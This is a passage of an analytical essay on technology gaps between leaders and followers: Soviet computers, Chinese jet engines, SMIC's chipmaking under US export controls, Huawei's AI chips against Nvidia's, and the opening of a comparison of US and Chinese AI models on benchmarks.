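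The controls also loosened as technologies aged. *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), a draft essay, says that CoCom removed its restrictions on a computer technology after about five years on average. This roughly indicates how long the controls delayed legal purchases, but not how long they delayed Soviet production, since a buyer does not learn how to make a computer's components by purchasing it.

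Soviet engineers still obtained much Western technology. In 1977 the Soviet oil industry bought an American Burroughs B 6700, the machine that had most influenced the Elbrus design, and the Moscow institute's engineers examined it closely. By then they had finished most of the Elbrus design, and their main problem was getting Soviet factories to produce the machine.

No comparable Soviet industry operated without export controls, so we can't tell how many years they added to the lag. Domestic failings probably mattered more, because they delayed projects even after Soviet engineers had a design or a complete foreign factory. The controls made those failings more damaging because designers couldn't buy better parts abroad. Since the two causes reinforced each other, there may be no meaningful way to divide the lag between them.

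### Why steady copying did not keep the lag steady

A follower can keep copying at the same rate and still fall further behind if its own research weakens. Under the constant-speed law, a follower that does its own research at half the leader's pace eventually doubles its lag if it stops that research. Copying IBM could have lengthened the Soviet lag by drawing people and factories away from original work.

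Copying can also slow as a technology becomes harder to manufacture. American companies were putting more and more of a computer's functions on single chips, which required better production equipment and tighter process control. Soviet engineers could work out what an American microprocessor did, but they often had to divide its functions among several chips because their factories could not reliably make it as a single chip.

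## Chinese and Western jet engines

China has struggled to mass-produce reliable jet engines, as the Soviet Union did with chips, even though China has had much more money and much better access to foreign technology than the Soviet Union had. Its most advanced fighter flew with Russian engines until about 2020, and its main airliner, the C919, still uses Western ones.

### What makes an engine hard to build

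A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas lets an engine of the same size produce more thrust. In a modern engine, the gas entering the turbine is hundreds of degrees hotter than the melting point of the metal blades, which also have to withstand enormous forces as they spin.

Engine makers grow each turbine blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because ordinary metal consists of many small crystals and tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them under heat and load. The blades have a thin ceramic coating and are hollow, so that cooler air can flow through them and out of tiny holes in the surface. Small errors matter throughout the engine. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the clearance around a rotating part can affect the whole system, according to *Why China Has Not Caught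 Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

A blade with a slight flaw may work perfectly in a test and fail after a few hundred hours. The time an engine can run between overhauls is therefore a better measure of a country's manufacturing ability than maximum thrust. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that the Chinese engines in a copy of Russia's Su-27 fighter at one point needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27 itself.

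Air forces can tolerate this better than airlines can. The aviation analyst Li Hanming explained in Dân trí's *Lo rủi ro từ nước ngoài, Trung Quốc tăng tốc chế tạo* that military engines fly less, get more maintenance and burn more fuel, and that their users can accept some risk of failure. An airliner engine has to be safe and economical with little maintenance, so success with one kind doesn't guarantee success with the other.

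### Fighter engines

China has bought foreign engines for decades. In 1975 Rolls-Royce agreed to sell it Spey engines for $200 million and let China use them in warplanes. More than 200 Chinese strike aircraft still fly with Speys, according to Wong's *China Still Borrows From the West For Highest Tech*.

China developed the WS-10 to compete with the American F110 and the Russian AL-31F, which both entered service in the mid-1980s. The WS-10 began to power Chinese J-11B fighters around 2010, about 25 years later, and took even longer to become reliable. China used Russian engines in the first J-20s, the stealth fighters it built to rival the American F-22.

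Accounts differ on when that changed. Gilli and Gilli wrote that the J-20 entered service in 2017 with Chinese engines, and that China switched back to Russian ones for three of the four J-20s at an air show in 2018. But ISIC Japan's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reports that early production aircraft apparently had Russian engines, and Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc sở hữu tiêm kích tàng hình J-20 số lượng cực* puts the switch to the WS-10C, an improved WS-10, in 2020. If the later accounts are right, China did not switch back in 2018, because Chinese engines had not yet replaced the Russian ones.

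By March 2023 the WS-10 powered four older types of fighter and some J-20s, according to Indian Defense News' *Chinese Executive Hints At Progress With J-20’s New WS-15 Engine* (2023). One of the older types, the J-10C, has a single engine, so an engine failure often means losing the aircraft. The air force's willingness to fly it with the WS-10 is better evidence of the engine's reliability than any statement by the manufacturer. In reaching this kind of broad, trusted use, the WS-10 was about 35 years behind the F110.

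China designed the J-20 for a more powerful engine, the WS-15. It keeps much of the engine's test history secret, but the flights that outsiders have seen allow a comparison with the F119, the engine of the F-22:

| Milestone | F119 | WS-15 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the fighter with two of the engines | September 1997 | June 2023 | about 26 years |
| Entry into service | 2005 | December 2025 at the earliest | at least 20 years |

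The J-20 itself entered service 12 years after the F-22, so the lag was much longer for the engine than for the aircraft.

In footage that appeared in March 2023, an official of the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC) said the WS-15 had achieved "mass production", but no J-20 had yet flown with two of them. The first production aircraft with the engine flew on 27 December 2025, according to *Китай направи пробив* in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, which summarizes a report in Military Watch Magazine. By late 2026 the factory was installing WS-15s on the production line instead of adding them to finished aircraft, according to VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*.

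One of the last obstacles was mass-producing single-crystal blades and turbine discs of consistent quality. Leaders struggle with this too. In 2023 the American company Pratt & Whitney disclosed a manufacturing defect in the powdered metal used for turbine discs and other parts of one of its airliner engines, and airlines had to have hundreds of engines inspected.

VietNamNet's figures for maximum thrust suggest that the gap in power has become small:

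| Engine | Fighter | Maximum thrust (kilonewtons) |
|---|---|---|
| WS-10C | earlier J-20 | about 137–147 |
| F119 | F-22 | 156 |
| WS-15 | newest J-20 | about 180–185 |
| F135 | F-35 | 191 |

The F135, the most powerful American fighter engine, produces 1.3 to 1.4 times as much thrust as the J-20's earlier engine, the WS-10C, and about 1.05 times as much as the later WS-15. The Chinese figures are outside estimates, though, and in 2021 ISIC Japan estimated the WS-15's thrust at 142 to 178 kilonewtons. A manufacturer can also get more thrust by building a larger engine, and thrust does not indicate how long the engine will last.

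### The C919's engine

The state-owned manufacturer COMAC rolled out the C919 in 2015 and first flew it in 2017. The aircraft received its Chinese type certificate in 2022 and entered commercial service in May 2023 (Tang, 2026, *China's C919 plateau variant completes maiden flight*). It uses the LEAP-1C engine from CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran.

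AECC's intended replacement is the CJ-1000A, whose development began in 2007. Its lag behind the LEAP family of engines has grown with each milestone:

| Milestone | LEAP | CJ-1000A | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ground run | September 2013 | May 2018 | under 5 years |
| First known flight on a test aircraft | October 2014 | March 2023 | over 8 years |
| Airline service | August 2016 | 2030 at the earliest | about 14 years or more |

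In November 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the CJ-1000A had completed most of its certification tests, though largely on the ground or in altitude simulators. A source at the Chinese certification authority hoped for approval in 2027 or 2028, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội địa lên C919*. Perrett's older *AECC Aiming To Certify C919 Engine In 2027* gave a target of 2027 and quoted a source who thought further delay was likely. If the new estimate holds, approval will come at most a year after that target.

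After the engine is certified, the C919 would need a second approval before airlines could fly it with that engine. Changing the engine of a certified airliner counts as a major design change, so COMAC would have to check the aircraft's structural loads, aerodynamics and flight controls again. Liu (2026) reports in *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing* that this could take another two years and that the engine will not be commercially available before 2030. An analyst quoted by Dân trí expected the first deliveries in 2027 or 2028, which leaves little time for the second approval. He expected mass production around 2030 and international certification years after that.

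AECC aims for the CJ-1000 series to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, according to HK01's *C919國產引擎據報適航取證收尾 長江-1000A油耗較進口降7%*. Meeting that target would put the follower ahead on an important measure. However, AirInsight (2025) judged the CJ-1000A's fan size and bypass ratio (the ratio of air passing around the engine's core to air passing through it) to be conservative compared with the LEAP's. A lower bypass ratio usually means higher fuel consumption, so there is reason to doubt the target until airlines have flown the engine.

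China's dependence on CFM caused problems in 2025. After China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, the United States suspended jet engine exports to China in May, then resumed them within weeks. COMAC had planned to deliver 75 C919s that year, but it delivered 15 according to Liu and 13 according to Dân trí. Deliveries remained low in 2026, when VietTimes reported only 12 by late November.

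### Why a stolen design is not enough

Gilli and Gilli wanted to explain why China had gained so little from foreign technology. They list licences and training from Russia, know-how from Israel, joint ventures with Western engine companies and the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. Chinese hackers also took about 50 terabytes of data from American defence servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. China spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine from 2010 to 2015, but it exploded during a ground test in 2015. In 2018 Chinese engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause of the engine's problems.

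Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation gives a follower an advantage only if the follower can easily build its absorptive capacity and the leader's know-how spreads easily. They think growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Because each part can interfere with many others, the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts.

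Absorptive capacity used to carry over fairly well from one industry to another. During the First World War, car makers could produce aircraft with the machines and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Military engines now require more precise machine tools than any commercial company uses, as well as special test facilities and experienced staff. A country can therefore be very good at making cars or phones and still be unable to copy a fighter engine. Chip-making equipment is similarly hard to copy.

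The second barrier is tacit knowledge. An engine company with complete drawings of a rival's turbine blade would know its shape and alloy, but perhaps not how fast to cool the mould so that the metal forms a single crystal, or which flaws are serious enough to scrap a casting. The rival's engineers learned these things by making blades, running them and examining the ones that failed. If a fault appears only after hundreds of hours of running, the company has to wait that long to find out whether each change has worked.

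This knowledge is also spread among many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could pass on only a small part of what the group knew. An organisation can even lose its own knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a nuclear warhead material it had last produced in the 1980s, it had few records, and most of the experts had left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million. No rival was withholding anything, so this is strong evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge.

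Gilli and Gilli also cite an estimate that restarting F-22 production only six years after it ended would cost $10 billion. That is weaker evidence, since much of the money would probably go toward new tools and suppliers.

### The dreadnought comparison

Gilli and Gilli contrast China's experience with Germany's in the naval race before the First World War. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had just over ten years' experience of building modern warships and limited access to British technology. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval programme, had also obstructed research on turbines. Germany still copied the new type within three to five years, and by 1910–11 its companies were making turbines as good as Britain's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells hit their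 targets, compared with 2.3 percent of German ones.

China, by contrast, began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017, when it was still inferior to the F-22. Development took about twenty years, as long as the F-22's had. Imitation apparently saved China little time, and most of the J-20's 12-year lag behind the F-22 came from China's later start.

China's cost advantage may be larger than the 14 to 20 percent that Gilli and Gilli give. The estimates they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. That is still modest for an aircraft with weaker engines.

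These two cases can't isolate the effect of complexity, because they also differ in other ways. Germany started much closer to the frontier than China did. Six inches of German armour gave roughly the same protection as eight inches of British armour, and Germany's chemical industry was superior to Britain's. In the 1990s, China had only produced combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Germany could therefore have caught up faster even if battleships had been as complex as stealth fighters. *Dreadnought* also erased much of Britain's lead by making its older battleships obsolete, whereas engine makers could keep building on what they already knew.

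### Objections and the record since 2019

The political scientist Robert Farley, in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), agreed that the argument holds for very advanced systems, but objected that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are easier to copy. He added that export controls, intellectual property and the arms trade also affect how technology spreads.

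Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that every part of a modern fighter has to be close to perfect, and that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft like the F-35. Their original article had already called some missiles cheap and unsophisticated, so they and Farley disagreed more about how much the simpler weapons matter than about engines.

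Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, published in *International Security* like the original article. Gilli and Gilli had criticised Michael Horowitz's earlier view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial work.

China has not been able to master fighter engines simply by stealing data. The first production J-20 with WS-15 engines flew ten years after the test explosion and more than 14 years after the last of the three big data thefts. If the CJ-1000A enters service in 2030, its development will have taken 23 years. These timescales support the claim that China had to repeat much of the work that Western companies had already done.

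China has made more progress on fighter engines since 2019 than Gilli and Gilli's article suggested it would. They quoted experts who thought China was one or two generations behind and unlikely to narrow the gap in the near term. They also warned that the WS-15 might not be powerful enough to make the J-20 a viable air combat fighter. Seven years later the engine was in production, with an estimated thrust well above that of the F119. ISIC Japan's 2021 report had forecast more accurately that the engine would enter service around 2025.

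Gilli and Gilli claimed that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply by copying, not that it was bound to fail. That claim has held up. Their statement that money alone cannot create the necessary industrial base now needs a qualification, because decades of spending, together with a great deal of foreign help and repeated failures, seem to have created one for fighter engines. The industrial base for civil engines is less developed. In 2026 Wong described China as still struggling to mass-produce large, high-quality turbofan blades.

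The engine gap also did not stop China from building a large stealth fleet. Kiến Thức estimated in 2026 that China had about 500 J-20s in front-line brigades and was building 100 to 120 a year. The fleet figure is rough because it assumes that each of 18 known brigades has a standard 28 aircraft. Production had already risen sharply after the J-20 switched in 2020 to the WS-10C, a domestic engine still less powerful than the F119. That engine was good enough to expand the fleet, although each aircraft performed less well than its designers had intended.

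### Whether the gap is stable

The gap in fighter engines has been closing slowly. Measured by first entry into service, the lag fell from about 25 years for the WS-10 to a little over 20 for the WS-15. That difference is within the uncertainty of the dates, and two engines are too few to establish a trend. The thrust ratio is clearer evidence that the gap is closing, but some of the narrowing is due to slow American progress. The F135 entered service in 2015 and is still the newest American fighter engine in use, so a successor could widen the gap again.

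No comparable public figures exist for how long the newest Chinese and American engines run between overhauls. The gap in durability may therefore be much larger than the gap in thrust, particularly since the Chinese air force took about ten years to trust the WS-10 after it entered service.

For airliner engines, the lag in commercial service passed ten years in 2026 and will grow by a year every year until the CJ-1000A carries passengers. If that happens in 2030, the lag will be about 14 years, shorter than for either fighter engine. But the CJ-1000A would then be new and barely tested by airlines, while the LEAP would be a mature engine. By the time the CJ-1000A is reliable, the LEAP's makers may have introduced a better engine.

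None of this is good evidence of a resting point. China's thefts and purchases of foreign technology might have revealed one, but the engine lag did not shrink and then return to its earlier size. It has lasted for decades mainly because China took so long to learn to make each new engine.

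## Chip manufacturing under export controls

Making chips, like making jet engines, requires very precise machines and a great deal of tacit knowledge. With chips, the United States has also tried to set the size of the gap by deciding which chips and chip-making machines China may buy. The leading manufacturer is TSMC of Taiwan, and its main rivals are Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The follower is SMIC, which makes processors for the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

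### What a process generation is

A process generation, or node, is a set of manufacturing steps and design rules that determines how small and closely packed a chip's transistors are. A new generation fits more transistors into the same area and usually needs less power for the same work.

Manufacturers name process generations in nanometres (nm), but names such as "7 nm" no longer describe any length on the chip. The closest wires in SMIC's best 7 nm-class process are 32.5 nm apart. Intel's "18A" stands for 1.8 nm but, according to Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*, competes with TSMC's 3 nm process. SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, perhaps partly to avoid provoking more sanctions.

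A single measurement can also mislead. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone chip by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the chip's closest wires were about 10 percent closer together than those in Intel's newest 18A processors. Yet SMIC's N+3 process, used to make the chip, fits 38 percent fewer transistors into a square millimetre than 18A can at its densest. Transistor density is the better measure of a process, although it leaves out speed, power use, cost and the share of chips that work.

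### How far behind SMIC is

The table gives the start of volume production or, for N+2 and N+3, the first phone that used the process. Figures in brackets are densities in millions of transistors per square millimetre.

| Generation | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC | SMIC's lag behind TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | mid-2015 | early 2015 | 2014 | late 2019 | over 4 years |
| 7 nm | April 2018 (91) | early 2019 | 2019 (101) | August 2023 (N+2, about 93) | over 5 years |
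| Improved 7 nm | 2020 (N6, 108) | – | – | November 2025 (N+3, 113) | about 5 years |
| 5 nm | spring 2020 (about 138) | 2020 | 2023 | not yet | over 6 years so far |
| 3 nm | December 2022 | June 2022 | late 2025 | not yet | nearly 4 years so far |

The densities for N6 and N+3 come from Ahmad and Wagner, and the N+2 figure follows from the cell sizes they report. The 7 nm figures for TSMC and Intel are older industry estimates, so small differences between columns mean little.

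SMIC had also been about four years behind TSMC when it reached 28 nm in 2015. Its lag at each launch therefore stayed between about four and five and a half years for a decade, which fits the definition of a stable gap. The 7 nm lag would be only three years if measured by the 7 nm-class bitcoin-mining chip SMIC shipped in 2021, but mining chips are small and simple, and phone processors are much harder to make.

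Between SMIC's launches of new processes, its lag behind TSMC grows by a year every year. TSMC had passed the density of N+3 by spring 2020, so SMIC was about five and a half years behind when N+3 appeared and six and a half by late 2026. TSMC had meanwhile begun making 2 nm chips. One AMD chip stacks a TSMC 2 nm layer on a TSMC 3 nm layer. Ahmad and Wagner put its combined density at 460. That averages 230 per layer, about twice the density of N+3.

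The lag will probably grow further. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but expect SMIC to need longer than the 27 months it took to go from N+2 to N+3. On that basis, N+4 would not arrive before 2028, nearly eight years after TSMC's 5 nm process.

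The gap is smaller when measured by the performance of finished phones. The Kirin 9030 Pro performed about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier, partly because good design made up for some of the manufacturing lag. It compares much worse on power efficiency. One of Apple's low-power cores did 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, or more than five times as much work per watt.

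### Yield and volume

A factory makes many chips at once on a round silicon wafer, and the yield is the share of them that work. If defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a chip, then

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

Large chips therefore suffer much more from an imperfect process. The defect rates here are only illustrative:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a phone chip (1.4 cm²) | Yield of a large AI chip (6 cm²) |
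|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 17% |

Tripling the defect rate cuts the output of phone chips by a quarter and of AI chips by 70 percent. Designers can recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty part of a chip and selling the rest. Even so, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 was good enough for phone chips but not for the much larger chips in data centres.

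SMIC does not publish its yields. 3DTested reports that its 7 nm-class yields are below TSMC's, particularly for large AI chips. A press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki put the yield of a 5 nm-class process at about 30 percent and its price at 50 percent above TSMC's. This is weak evidence, since no teardown has yet found a product made with such a process.

Estimates of volume disagree too. 3DTested gives a projection of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips reaching 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), sources quoted by the newspaper Nikkei put China's total output of chips at 7 nm and below at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years. The SMIC projection may include 14 nm chips, and it measures capacity, which factories do not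 always fully use. For scale, TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its chip generations, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Whichever estimate is right, supply is short. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, said in autumn 2026 that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that phone chips and AI chips compete for it (The Indian Express, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*). A second manufacturer, Hua Hong, expected to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 process technology to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

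### Lithography and how SMIC manages without the best machines

Lithography prints a chip's pattern onto the wafer with light. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describe the main methods. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and immersion DUV machines add a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which prints the finest patterns in fewer steps.

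EUV light is very hard to produce and control. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at about 200,000 °C that gives off the light. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, at around $250 million each. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China.

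SMIC instead uses immersion DUV machines several times on the same layer. One exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart. To get closer spacing, engineers print temporary lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each. This double patterning reduces the spacing to about 40 nm, and repeating the process on the walls halves it again to about 20 nm.

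SMIC uses repeated patterning for the smallest parts of N+3, while TSMC needs at most double patterning for its comparable N6 wires. The extra steps make SMIC's chips more expensive and misalignment between patterns more likely. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC can continue this way for a few more generations, but each will cost more and leave less margin for error.

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed N+1, N+2 and N+3 with equipment it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. Huawei said in September 2026 that its newest phone chip was free of American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*), but a chip can meet that description even if it was made on foreign machines.

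Huawei is also trying to depend less on smaller transistors. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in October 2026, uses a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits so that signals travel shorter distances. LogicFolding requires more wafers, which are already scarce. Huawei aims for a density of 295 by 2031, counting all the layers in a stack, but by the same measure AMD's stacked TSMC chip reaches 460 in 2026.

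### China's own lithography machines

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. ASML sold its first immersion machines in the mid-2000s, so the lag is about 20 years. It could be longer if measured by reliable use in factories. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said that China had attracted attention a few years earlier with a 193 nm machine, but that he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

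A secret project in Shenzhen completed an EUV prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, reverse-engineered ASML's machines using parts from older ones. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype's main weakness was its optics, because the team could not get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

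ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, 24 years before China. ASML's machines first produced commercial chips in 2019. If China makes working chips in 2030, it will do so 11 years after that, but this gap isn't comparable with the earlier one because the Chinese machine would still be a prototype. China has the advantage of knowing that EUV works, and it has hired people with some of the tacit knowledge.

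In a separate effort, the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in 2026 that it said produced more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, and its earlier sources of 125 to 150 watts were far from sufficient, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Langdao also seems to have measured its power at a more favourable point than ASML does. The company promised a commercial product in three to five years, but experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

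### American attempts to choose the gap

For years the United States let China buy chips and machines that were somewhat behind the frontier. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described this policy as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said that this was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

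The earlier policy aimed at a bounded gap, so the limit on exports could rise as the frontier advanced, much as CoCom had loosened its restrictions on ageing computers. Sullivan's formula sets no target size for the gap. If the export limit then stays fixed, the ratio between the leader's best chip and the best chip it may sell grows as the leader improves.

Before the speech, the United States had pressed the Netherlands from 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and in 2019 it had restricted American companies from dealing with Huawei. The much broader rules of October 2022 covered powerful AI chips, equipment for making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, and the work of Americans in advanced Chinese chip factories. Reuters describes the aim as keeping China "at least a generation behind" in chip-making, a more modest goal than Sullivan's.

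Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to the 2022 limits with versions of its chips that exchanged data more slowly with other chips. The United States restricted those versions in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 for China. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips.

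| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit calculations a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | about 2,250 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 780 | 3.2 |

The H100's peak speed was 6.7 times the H20's, and the B200's was 15 times the H20's. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained AI model answers, so the H20 was much closer to the frontier for running models than for training them.

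In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

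In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and formal rules followed in January 2026. The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's peak speed, so this nearly restored the sliding scale, with a gap of about one generation. But in February 2026 Nvidia said that the United States had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, that it had earned no revenue from them yet, and that it did not know whether China would let the chips in. A leader can limit the gap by offering to sell chips, but the follower can refuse to buy them and accept a larger gap.

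### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei's Ascend 910C came out in 2025 with a peak speed that Nvidia's H100 had passed in 2022, a lag of about two and a half years. That is half of SMIC's lag in manufacturing, partly because Huawei joined two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, which uses twice as many of the scarce dies. Huawei's next design does not seem to have narrowed the gap. Its published plans gave the Ascend 950, its chip for 2026, about half the H100's speed in 8-bit calculations.

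Some of Huawei's early progress relied on TSMC rather than SMIC. TSMC made Ascend dies for a Chinese intermediary, more than two million by outside estimates, before it discovered in 2024 that they were reaching Huawei. Counting all Ascend chips as domestic output would therefore overstate what Chinese factories could produce at the time.

The gap is much wider in total output. According to 3DTested, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could build as many as 1.2 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2025, enough for 600,000 two-die chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply in China. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire was arguing for keeping the controls, and his figures depend on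 uncertain forecasts of Huawei's production. But even if he underestimated Huawei's relative output by a factor of three, Nvidia would produce about eight times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. In September 2026 Huawei said that it could not make enough Ascend 950s to meet demand in China.

### Do controls hold China back or push it forward?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls keep the follower behind, while critics argue that they push the follower to build its own industry and eventually need nothing from the leader. Both effects can occur at once. In the constant-speed law, controls reduce the rate of diffusion, while the follower's response raises the speed of its own research. If controls halved the rate of diffusion, a follower whose own research ran at 20 percent of the leader's pace would have to raise it to 60 percent to keep the same lag.

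There is good evidence that controls have made advanced chips more expensive and scarcer in China. SMIC needs extra steps for N+3 because it has no EUV machines, and people involved in the Chinese EUV project told Reuters that restrictions had slowed progress for years and constrained Huawei's production. How much the controls lengthened SMIC's lag is less clear. SMIC was already about four years behind at 28 and 14 nm, before most of the controls. Intel, which could buy any machine it wanted, reached the 5 nm and 3 nm classes about three years after TSMC. Two other large manufacturers, GlobalFoundries and UMC, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because of the cost. SMIC might therefore have fallen further behind even without controls.

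The fate of those two companies also supports the critics to some extent. SMIC stayed in a race that better-equipped followers had left, probably because the Chinese state and Huawei wanted a domestic supplier at almost any cost. Controls strengthened that motive and gave Chinese toolmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign machines. Huawei and its partners also had to write their own chip-design software. But China had already made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, so controls did not create the ambition. Some critics also have a commercial interest in opposing controls. ASML's finance chief said in 2026 that the MATCH Act, a proposed American law, would push China to build its own tools, but such laws also threaten ASML's sales.

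Comparing different tools within China would help to separate the two effects. If controls speed up the industry's progress, Chinese suppliers should have progressed faster in tools that came under control than in those China could still import freely, and the difference should have appeared only after the controls began. The comparison would have to use chips made at a commercial yield, because state-backed projects have a strong incentive to publicize prototypes. It would also have to account for governments' tendency to restrict the machines that are hardest to copy.

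Sales of the H200 could provide another test of whether imports weaken China's own chip industry. If they do, large sales should leave Huawei with unsold chips and reduce investment in new factories. The test will be informative only once Chinese production can meet demand. Until then, imported chips will mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing domestic ones.

If SMIC is making chips in volume on a 5 nm-class process before 2028, or if a Chinese EUV machine is producing commercial chips around 2030, that would suggest the push has been stronger than Ahmad and Wagner's analysis implies. If SMIC is still selling variants of N+3 in 2029, the controls will have held it back for at least that long, unless its yields and costs show that it would have stalled even with EUV.

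## American and Chinese AI models, 2023–2026

China produces a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does, but its best AI models are fairly close to American ones. Most estimates from 2026 put them between four and nine months behind, and some leaderboards show almost no difference.

The models compared here are large language models, which write text and computer code and can increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run or modify them, while the leading American models are closed and available only through a hosted service.

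### Estimates in months

Two government bodies have run their own tests of the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks, in an analysis quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

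Two later articles also estimate the gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a finding by Mozilla, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how large the gap might become.

| Period | Comparison | Estimate by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
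| January 2023–October 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed models | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | CAISI | about 8 months |
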